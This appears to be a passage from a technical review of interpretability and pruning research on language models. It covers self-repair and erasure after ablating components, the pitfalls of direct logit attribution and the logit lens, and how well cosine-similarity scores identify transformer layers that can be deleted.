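Rushing and Nanda suspected that ablating a whole layer might be too drastic, and that smaller ablations would give cleaner results. They therefore ablated single attention heads, not whole sublayers, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. Their texts came from the Pile, a large general collection on which Pythia was trained. They measured self-repair as the part of the head's direct effect that did not show up as a loss in the output. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. (This measure counts reduced erasure as self-repair.)

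The results were still noisy. For the same head, the model made up for almost none of the lost contribution on some tokens and more than all of it on others, so removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, those effects had no clear relationship to the loss from ablation. Self-repair could also be negative for a helpful head, meaning that later components did worse without it. An average over many tokens therefore poorly predicts what happens on any single token.

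Part of the self-repair came from the final normalisation, which enlarges the remaining logits when an ablation reduces the norm of the final state. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across models.

That estimate is rough, as they acknowledge. It covers only the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest, and it counts percentages below 0 as 0 and those above 100 as 100. Without these two steps, the averages were too extreme to be useful. But clipping the percentages makes the average ambiguous, because it would also be 30 per cent if normalisation more than made up for the head on three tokens in ten and did nothing on the other seven. The figure is also a share of the direct effect, not of the repair. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the model makes up for 0.6, of which normalisation supplies 0.3, then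 normalisation accounts for 30 per cent of the direct effect but half of the repair.

Feed-forward neurons supplied much of the remaining compensation. Rushing and Nanda examined the final feed-forward sublayer, which has 11,008 neurons in Llama 7B. In over 40 per cent of cases, a single neuron there made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. The neurons that compensated most had often lowered the correct word's score in the ordinary run and lowered it less after the ablation. These neurons differed from text to text, and in Pythia-160M no neuron ranked among the top ten on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

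On those tokens, the whole final feed-forward sublayer almost always raised the correct word's score, even though its most helpful neuron usually lowered it. Direct logit attribution for the whole sublayer would therefore show a positive contribution but not the erasure inside it.

It is unclear why models can compensate for ablation, since nobody ablates them in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues rule out dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, as the cause because their model was trained without it. They conjecture that training may sometimes break a component, which would favour models that can compensate.

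Rushing and Nanda discuss a different idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers refine a draft of the prediction held in the hidden state, each reducing the remaining error. If one head fails to do its task, the state still shows that the task is undone, and a later head can do it. In support, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input, as if the task were already done. But heads with basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to benefit from self-repair.

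Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no component needs to take over after an ablation. In their account, some later components always counteract a signal in proportion to its strength, so ablating the signal leaves them less to counteract. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then changed the signal from these neurons in steps, from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement.

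Of 81 later directions (mostly single neurons or parts of attention heads), 68 responded approximately linearly to the signal, with 52 moving against it and 16 moving with it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance in responses at two intermediate strengths, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere in the models.

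Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the cases they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. The two results need not conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced a signal with its opposite, which does not necessarily shorten the final state vector the way removing a head usually does.

### When direct logit attribution misleads

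When a later component erases part of what an earlier one wrote, direct logit attribution still counts the earlier component's whole contribution. Treating that score as the component's effect on the answer therefore overstates the effect.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied how models complete sentences about Mary and John. Retrieval heads raise the correct name's logit relative to the other name's, and copy-suppression heads then lower it. In Pythia-410M, the copy-suppression heads reduced the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, equal to a quarter of the final lead.

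Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads from this model that had a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits. The correct name's lead grew by about 0.05, instead of falling by 0.5 as direct logit attribution would predict. These heads do retrieve the name in the ordinary run, although the ablation result alone might suggest that they do nothing useful.

The logit lens was misleading in the same models. In the four smaller Pythia models, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the correct name's lead rose above its final value at an intermediate depth and then fell, so a reading taken at the peak would overstate the model's preference. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters had no such peak and compensated less. In Pythia-12B, a direct loss of 0.5 led to a loss of about 0.38 at the output. Direct effects were therefore a better guide to ablation in the largest model than in the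 smallest, at least on this task.

Later sublayers can also cancel an earlier output almost immediately. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring blocks add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, a block's contribution tended to oppose the previous block's, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Most of the correction came from feed-forward sublayers, whose outputs opposed those of both the preceding attention and feed-forward sublayers, while attention outputs tended to align with one another.

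Patrawala and colleagues estimated how a block responds to a small change in each direction of its input. Of the fifty directions in which the previous block's contribution was strongest, the block cancelled many almost completely and strengthened others. These fifty directions accounted for about 15 per cent or more of the contribution's variance, so the result does not describe all of it. A sublayer difference may therefore contain some components that last and others that the next block removes, and the difference alone does not show which are which.

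The erasure that Patrawala and colleagues found is probably not the same as the one McGrath and colleagues found. It was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, while the one McGrath and colleagues found occurred in late feed-forward sublayers. It was also absent from GPT-2, a family in which Rushing and Nanda, as well as Gupta and colleagues, found compensation. Patrawala and colleagues compared whole vectors, so part of the opposition may lie in directions that hardly affect any word's score.

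### Whether the result holds for newer models

A limited search up to autumn 2026 found no study that repeats the Hydra experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, unembedding and ablating every attention and feed-forward sublayer. Three recent studies confirm parts of it, but for components other than individual sublayers. Gupta and colleagues ablated sets of attention heads on one task, Ahmad and colleagues altered single neurons, and Patrawala and colleagues examined whole blocks without comparing vocabulary readings with ablation. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier.

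There is now evidence of compensation in many model families. But the figures of 92 and 70 per cent still come from one model from 2023, and the Pythia results suggest that the restored share can vary greatly with model size. It fell from more than the whole loss in the 410-million-parameter model to about a quarter in the 12-billion-parameter model.

### Telling the explanations apart

A small ablation effect can mean that a sublayer contributes little, that a later sublayer replaced its contribution, or that a later sublayer was already cancelling it. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted whole blocks or swapped neighbouring ones. Models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-word accuracy, and the middle blocks mattered least. They suggest redundancy or self-repair as explanations, but deletion alone cannot distinguish between them.

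How much this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to delete a sublayer needs the total effect, including compensation, because the shortened model will also compensate in use. The same measurement can badly mislead a researcher who wants to know how the intact model reached its answer. Rushing and Nanda add that a search for the components behind a task only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation rarely hides them, though complete compensation can.

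Further tests can separate the explanations. Suppose that ablating sublayer A lowers a word's logit by 0.5, and that only one later sublayer, B, could have responded. If we ignore normalisation, the three explanations might look like this:

| | No compensation | Self-repair by B | Erasure by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B's score, ordinary run | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
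| B's score, A ablated | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from ablating B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Loss from ablating both | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from ablating A with B held fixed | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Recording B's score in both runs distinguishes all three cases and takes the least work, since it needs no additional ablated runs. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect this way. But the score measures only B's direct contribution to the word. They point out that a later sublayer might also replace features that other sublayers use, which would not show up in the later sublayer's own score.

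Ablating A and B together reveals a backup, because the joint loss of 2.5 is larger than the sum of the two separate losses. This comparison requires a run in which only B is ablated, since B also has an effect in the ordinary run. A real model has many candidates for B, and testing all pairs takes a lot of compute. Testing only the candidates whose scores changed most after the first ablation shortens the list.

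Holding B at its output from the ordinary run prevents it from responding but keeps its usual contribution. This shows that compensation took place, but not whether it was self-repair or reduced erasure. Holding every later sublayer and the final scale fixed would only give back the direct effect, so the test is informative when it holds a few components at a time. Gupta and colleagues did this with attention heads, after removing retrieval heads with a direct effect of 0.8 to 0.9 logits:

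| Pythia model | Direct loss | Loss with all responses allowed | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and copy-suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, holding both groups of heads fixed restored nearly all the direct loss, so their responses explain most of the compensation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, holding the backup heads fixed increased the loss by 0.30, even though the recorded changes in attention scores totaled only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in many heads may partly cancel in that sum, but have not tested this. A small total change in later scores is therefore weak evidence that nothing compensated.

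One drawback of the method is that holding heads at their ordinary outputs can disturb later computation, because those outputs no longer fit the altered state around them. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, for example, the loss rose to twice the direct loss, which is more than the missing compensation alone can explain. Gupta and colleagues used heads that had responded little as a control, which helps show how much damage the holding does.

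Changing the strength of a contribution is another test, but the direction of the change matters. In the earlier example, one later sublayer adds max(0, 0.5 − z), which fills a gap, and another adds −z, which cancels. Reducing z from its normal value of 0.5 to 0 doesn't distinguish them, because both outputs rise linearly by 0.5. Doubling z to 1 does, because the gap-filling sublayer still adds nothing, while the cancelling one subtracts 1 instead of 0.5. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a block's contribution, the next block opposed it more strongly, as we would expect if it also corrects the previous block in ordinary runs.

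The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the straight lines of Ahmad and colleagues, because a weakened signal would produce a straight line with either kind of sublayer. Their better evidence for constant opposition is that some later components already opposed the verdict before the signal was altered.

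## When a small difference matters: size compared with removal

Engineers who want a smaller and faster language model often delete the blocks or sublayers with the lowest cosine distance between input and output. They assume a part that barely changes the hidden state's direction can be removed without much harm. In a pre-norm model, deleting a part is equivalent to permanently zero-ablating it, so every pruned model tests whether removing parts that make a small difference has a small effect.

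### Deleting attention sublayers

*ShortGPT* applied the cosine score to whole blocks. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied it to attention and feed-forward sublayers separately. In many middle and late blocks, attention scored far lower than the feed-forward sublayer. They concluded that attention was the more redundant of the two and deleted the lowest-scoring attention sublayers.

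*Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) repeated this procedure on the first and second versions of Llama 13B, which each have 40 blocks, and compared it with deleting whole blocks chosen by the *ShortGPT* score. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of reading, reasoning and common sense, and speed relative to the full model.

| Deleted | Accuracy, Llama 1 | Accuracy, Llama 2 | Speed |
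|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 67.8% | 1.00 |
| 4 attention sublayers | 67.6% | 68.1% | 1.06 |
| 8 attention sublayers | 66.6% | 67.6% | 1.12 |
| 16 attention sublayers | 66.4% | 66.4% | 1.30 |
| 4 blocks | 63.9% | 66.1% | 1.10 |
| 8 blocks | 56.7% | 58.6% | 1.25 |

Deleting 16 of the 40 attention sublayers lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, while deleting eight blocks lowered it by 9 to 11 points and gave a smaller speedup. The comparison is slightly unfair to block deletion. A feed-forward sublayer has about twice as many parameters as an attention sublayer, so eight blocks contain about 50% more parameters than 16 attention sublayers.

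Saikumar and Varghese measured the perplexity of Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on Llama, before and after deleting attention sublayers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The full model scored 5.95. Deleting the seven attention sublayers with the lowest cosine scores raised this to 6.24, but deleting seven at random raised it to 67. The cosine score therefore helps identify which attention sublayers a model can spare.

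Multiple-choice accuracy does not reflect all of the damage, though. In the first Llama model, deleting 16 attention sublayers raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.1 to about 8.6, which means the model typically gave the actual next token about 40 per cent less probability.

Saikumar and Varghese think that late attention sublayers learn during training to suppress their own outputs. Part of their argument is that a cosine near 1 between the states before and after a sublayer implies an output near zero. This doesn't follow, because a large output in the same direction as the state also gives a cosine of 1. Their direct measurements of output length are better evidence. In Llama 13B, attention outputs were about 1.4 times as long as the state in the first block, 0.3 times as long in blocks 5 to 16, and 0.08 times as long in the last block.

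Another proposed score needs no text. It is the size of the product of a sublayer's query and key matrices, which determine how tokens attend to each other. Selecting 16 sublayers to delete by this score gave 12 of the same sublayers as the cosine score in one Llama model and 14 in the other, where two random selections would share about six. Accuracy after deletion was nearly the same with either score.

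A score that ignores the sublayer difference can work just as well for pruning, so successful pruning is weak evidence that the difference measures a sublayer's function. Under both scores, most of the sublayers removed were late ones. Deleting attention sublayers from the last layer backward, without any score, would show how much of the scores' success depends on depth alone.

### A tiny change that decides the answer

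In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a block can have an arbitrarily low cosine score and still be essential. For any set of distinct labelled texts and any positive number ε, however small, they show that there is a transformer with three properties:

- It labels every text correctly.
- One of its middle blocks has a cosine score of ε, lower than that of any other block.
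- Without that block, it labels every text wrongly.

Three coordinates and three blocks are enough to show the main idea of the proof. Suppose the model answers A if the first coordinate of the final state is larger than the second, and B otherwise. It ignores the third coordinate. Suppose also that A is the right answer for every text.

| Step | State afterwards | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | |
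| Block 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Block 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Block 3 multiplies the first coordinate by 101 and clears the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The full model outputs A. Removing block 2 leaves block 3 with nothing to multiply, so the final state is (0, 1, 0) and the model outputs B. Replacing 100 with a larger number can bring block 2's score arbitrarily close to zero. The general proof gives each possible label its own coordinate.

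The construction needs a later block that amplifies the small change. Hinostroza and colleagues call this amplification a snowball effect. The construction also needs a coordinate that the answer doesn't depend on, so that other blocks can change the state's direction a lot without affecting the answer. Massive activations in real models can affect the score in a similar way.

The theorem shows that such a block is possible, but not that it is common. In a pre-norm model, block 3 would receive a normalised state whose first coordinate is about 0.017 and would have to turn this into an output of 100, an increase by a factor of nearly 6,000. Amplification is easier to imagine when it is spread over many blocks. For example, ten blocks that each enlarge a signal by 58 per cent together enlarge it about a hundredfold.

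### How often the score misleads

To test the score in trained models, Hinostroza and colleagues deleted whole blocks, rather than single sublayers, one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo. They used ten datasets, including web text, code, mathematics and common-sense questions, and left out the first two and last two blocks, leaving 28 per model.

The correlation between a block's cosine score and the change in accuracy after deleting it was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The negative sign means that deleting blocks with higher scores tended to cause larger losses, as one would hope. But the relationship is weak. Squaring the correlations shows that the score accounts for about 21, 5 and 2 per cent of the variation in the accuracy change.

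Two choices probably make these correlations weaker than an engineer would find in practice. Hinostroza and colleagues left out the outermost blocks because those blocks are obviously important, but the score correctly rates them as important, so including them would strengthen the correlation. They also pooled the ten datasets. A block's cosine score hardly changes between datasets, while the effect of deleting it changes a lot, so no score that ignores the task could correlate strongly with the pooled results. Averaging the effect of deleting each block across datasets before computing the correlation would show whether the cosine score identifies blocks that are expendable in general.

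The clearest failure is block 16 of OLMo. Its cosine score is very low, but deleting it lowered accuracy by 66 per cent on average over the ten datasets, and to the level of guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. (Their measure counts only accuracy above chance. On a test with four options, a fall from 65 to 45 per cent is a loss of half.)

Hinostroza and colleagues take block 16 as a natural example of the snowball effect. A low score and a large loss are not enough to establish this, because the block could also write a short vector in a direction to which the unembedding is very sensitive. Comparing the hidden states of the full and shortened models after each later block would help settle this, since the gap between them should grow if later blocks amplify the difference.

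They also ranked the 28 blocks from least to most important, once by cosine score and once by measured loss. The two ranks differed in 93.8 per cent of cases, compared with the 96.4 per cent expected from a random order, where each block has a one in 28 chance of the right rank. Out of 840 comparisons, the two ranks matched about 52 times, where chance would give 30.

Exact ranks are also a harsh standard when many middle blocks matter about equally, since a different sample of questions could reorder them. Hinostroza and colleagues therefore count substantial errors separately and report them in 53.6 per cent of cases. They do not state how many places count as substantial, and the chance level depends heavily on that number:

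| Largest error still treated as small | Substantial errors in a random order |
|---|---|
| 5 places | 64.5% |
| 6 places | 58.9% |
| 7 places | 53.6% |

The cosine score did no better than a random order if errors of up to seven places counted as small, but noticeably better if the limit was five. The 53.6 per cent figure can't be interpreted without knowing the limit, so the correlations and individual blocks such as OLMo's block 16 are better evidence.

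Deletion also shows that a layer's importance can depend strongly on the task. He and colleagues had inferred that it depends little on the task, because they found similar cosine scores on different datasets. Deleting OLMo's block 14 lowered accuracy by about 41 per cent on a mathematics dataset and by only 1 per cent on a code dataset. Deleting Mistral's block 23 raised accuracy by about 25 per cent on the mathematics dataset and lowered it by about 6 per cent on the code dataset. A block can turn the state by a similar angle on both kinds of text even if only one kind of answer depends on that change.

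### Ranking blocks by measured loss

The obvious alternative is to rank blocks by how much deleting them harms the model. Some pruning methods delete the block whose removal raises perplexity least, and Hinostroza and colleagues propose using the drop in accuracy instead. They compared both criteria with the cosine score by deleting a quarter of Llama 3 8B, one piece at a time, and recomputing the scores after each deletion.

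The results depend on the calibration data, which are the texts used to compute the scores. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks. The full model scored 70.0 per cent.

| Calibration data | Cosine score | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions from the benchmark being tested | 59.5% | 54.9% | 67.5% |
| A mixture of training questions from all eight | 60.1% | 47.1% | 65.0% |
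| C4, a collection of general web text | 59.7% | 52.7% | 50.2% |

With questions like those in the final test, the accuracy ranking lost only 2.5 points, while the cosine score lost 10.5. With general web text, the accuracy ranking did much worse than the cosine score. Ranking by perplexity did worse than the cosine score with all three kinds of data, even though it measures an actual effect of deletion. Measuring an effect of deletion exactly can therefore be less useful than a rough proxy if that effect is not the one that matters.

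Noise may explain part of the problem with C4. Hinostroza and colleagues scored only the last token of each of 1,500 texts. If a model predicts half of those tokens correctly, chance alone moves its accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points, which could hide the difference between two fairly unimportant blocks.

Recomputing the scores after each deletion also matters, because a block's importance depends on which others remain. Ranking Mistral's blocks once by accuracy on the mathematics dataset and deleting the lowest eight together reduced accuracy to 22 per cent. Deleting one block at a time and ranking the rest again gave 44 per cent. Self-repair is one possible reason, since a backup looks expendable until the part it backs up is deleted. For the cosine score, the two procedures gave nearly identical results.

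The choice of score can also change a scientific conclusion. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues (2025) used cosine similarity to choose which blocks to delete. Accuracy on MMLU's knowledge questions held up at first, but accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems and HellaSwag's common-sense questions fell as soon as they deleted blocks. They suggested that reasoning requires all the layers.

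Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B with blocks chosen by accuracy. The model still scored over 75 per cent on HellaSwag after 22 per cent of its layers were removed, and its GSM8K score fell little after two deletions. So the earlier collapse on HellaSwag came at least partly from deleting the wrong blocks. Some of the improvement came from choosing blocks one at a time instead of in contiguous groups, because this also made the fall less abrupt when they used the cosine score.

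### Blocks that mathematics depends on

Even with a better ranking, a few blocks may be indispensable for some tasks. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed one block at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Removing certain blocks, mainly block 23 in Qwen and blocks 15 and 18 in Llama, reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 60 to 80 per cent. The same blocks remained critical in versions of the models that had been trained further. On TriviaQA's factual questions, the largest falls were between 10 and 30 per cent, excluding those from removing blocks at the ends of the models.

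Nepal and colleagues also zeroed the sublayers separately. In Qwen's block 23 and Llama's block 15, both sublayers contributed to the loss. In Llama's block 18, removing attention had little effect, while removing the feed-forward sublayer did about as much damage as removing the whole block. A score for the whole block would not have distinguished these cases.

One of their examples shows how narrow the damage can be. Qwen without block 23 was asked how long a girl takes to read 120 pages if she reads eight pages in 20 minutes. It set out the right steps in fluent English and worked out a speed of 0.4 pages per minute, but then gave 120 divided by 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Such slips easily spoil long solutions. If each of ten steps is right 95 per cent of the time, the whole solution is right 60 per cent of the time, but at 80 per cent per step this falls to 11 per cent. A modest effect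 on each step could cause a large fall in accuracy, which may be one reason mathematics seems more fragile than recall.

This study also offers some evidence that large changes and importance can coincide. Nepal and colleagues sorted the hidden states of a text's tokens into clusters at each depth and compared them with the clusters after the first block. On mathematics, the clusters changed most in a region that included the critical blocks, while on factual questions they changed little anywhere. But this region covered about six blocks in each family, only one or two of which were critical. The analysis, which Nepal and colleagues describe as exploratory, also used only one long prompt per task.

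### Late blocks in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each block's contribution and the effect of skipping that block in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 blocks. Their main results come from ten randomly chosen GSM8K problems.

The relative norm of the contributions was fairly steady in the first half of the model, then fell sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again only in the last few blocks. The cosine between a contribution and the state turned positive at about the same depth as the drop. The cosine between neighbouring states was high throughout and often close to 1, so a score based on it would have hidden much of this pattern.

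They then skipped one block at a time and measured how much the contribution of every later block changed:

```
relative change = ‖ordinary contribution − contribution after skipping‖
                  / ‖ordinary contribution‖
```

If a later block adds (2, 0) in the ordinary run and (1.5, 0.5) after the skip, the relative change is 0.35. They also measured the change in the output probabilities as the length of the vector of differences. If the probabilities change from 0.73 for "Warsaw" and 0.27 for "Poland" to 0.27 for "Warsaw" and 0.73 for "Poland", that length is 0.65.

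Blocks in the second half of the model made small contributions, and skipping one barely changed what later blocks contributed. But it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier block did. Someone who looked only at the fall in the relative norm could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the second half did very little.

A variant of the experiment helps to explain this. Csordás and colleagues skipped a block only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping blocks in the second half of the model now had little effect on later computation or predictions, except for a few blocks at the very top. Logit lens readings also began to approach the final prediction at about the depth where the contributions shrank. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token and does not compute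 results that later tokens reuse.

This may also explain why models can lose many late attention sublayers and still do well on multiple-choice tests. Choosing among four options needs much less precision than matching the probabilities of thousands of possible next words.

Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect on any token across the ten problems, which weakens the evidence that late blocks matter. Suppose that skipping a block changes the output by 0.5 on one token in a thousand and has no effect on the others. The maximum is 0.5, as it would be if every token changed by that much, but the average is 0.0005. Reporting the average as well would distinguish the two cases.

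The pattern also varies between models. It was similar in the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but the relative norms of late contributions declined less in Qwen 3. Qwen 3 32B seemed to use all its layers, and its early blocks contributed less than its late ones. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) also found that skipping late layers had weak effects in most of the protein models they tested.

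### Weights and ablation costs in attention residuals

In models with attention residuals, each sublayer receives a weighted mixture of earlier states, and anyone can read the weights from an ordinary run. Because the model assigns these weights, they might seem a better guide to importance than a length or an angle. Javadov tested whether they predict the effect of ablation.

The 28-layer model had 600 million parameters. Each of the 200 prompts listed key-value pairs, and the model then had to give the value for one of the keys. Javadov removed one kind of source at a time from the mixtures, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one again, and measured how much the log probability of the correct answer fell.

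| Source | Weight, attention | Cost, attention | Weight, FFN | Cost, FFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Latest completed group of layers | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Older completed groups | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Running sum of the current group | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

In the input to the feed-forward sublayers, the running sum had more than twice the weight of the embedding, but removing the embedding hurt performance five times as much as removing the running sum. The latest completed group had about a tenth of the weight in both the feed-forward and attention sublayers, and removing it had almost no effect.

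Averaging over depth may account for part of this mismatch. Almost all the damage from removing the embedding came from the first third of the layers, where a sublayer has few sources and the embedding may well have a larger weight than its overall average. Comparing weight with damage at each depth would be a fairer test. The size of a contribution also depends on the length of the vector being weighted, so 0.2 times a vector of length 50 is longer than 0.6 times a vector of length 10.

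The experiment covers one small model, which answered only 54 per cent of the questions correctly on an artificial task. The experiment also removed inputs to the sublayers, not their outputs, so it doesn't directly test the relative norm or the cosine score. But it does show that researchers need to check even weights the model has learned to use. Javadov recommends treating these weights as hypotheses to test by ablation.

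### What pruning needs from a score

The best argument for the cosine score is its speed, because it needs no separate run for each block. Deleting a quarter of Llama 3 8B took Hinostroza and colleagues 4 to 14 minutes with the cosine score, depending on the dataset, and one to eight hours with accuracy. They estimate that deleting half of a 70-billion-parameter model with the accuracy method would take one to eight and a half days on two high-end processors.

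The cosine score also needs no correct answers, unlike accuracy on a benchmark. Perplexity doesn't need them either, because the text itself supplies the next word. More importantly, the cosine score depends little on the choice of text. In the tests on Llama 3 8B, it gave an average accuracy of about 60 per cent whatever the calibration data, while the accuracy method gave between 56 and 63 per cent when the calibration questions came from a single benchmark. An engineer who doesn't know what a model's users will ask may reasonably prefer the cosine score.

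Retraining reduces the disadvantage further. Hinostroza and colleagues briefly retrained the shortened models on each task and obtained these average accuracies:

| Share deleted | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine score | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 73.2% | 72.6% | 62.7% |
| Half | 60.9% | 53.6% | 46.9% |

When a quarter of the model was deleted, ranking by cosine score worked almost as well as ranking by accuracy, and both were about ten points better than random deletion. Ranking by accuracy was clearly better only when half the model was deleted. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test questions to decide when to stop retraining.

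Pruning can tolerate a poor ranking for two reasons. An engineer needs only one set of blocks that the model can spare, and there may be many. The engineer can also test the pruned model, so a serious mistake will show up before anyone uses it.

An explanation of a particular sublayer has neither safeguard. If a researcher infers from a low score that OLMo's block 16 does very little, the conclusion is wrong even if the score works well on average, and only deleting that block would reveal the mistake. A pruned model that performs well also doesn't show that the deleted parts did nothing in the original, since the remaining parts may compensate or the test may not cover what the deleted parts did.

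An engineer pruning a model can combine the two methods. In a model with 32 blocks, and so 64 sublayers, the engineer could use the cosine score to pick the 20 lowest-scoring sublayers and then delete only those, one at a time. This takes 20 extra runs per text instead of 64. It would catch a sublayer whose small difference has a large effect, but it would miss any sublayer that changes the state a great deal and can still be removed without changing the answer, as block 1 can in the proof.
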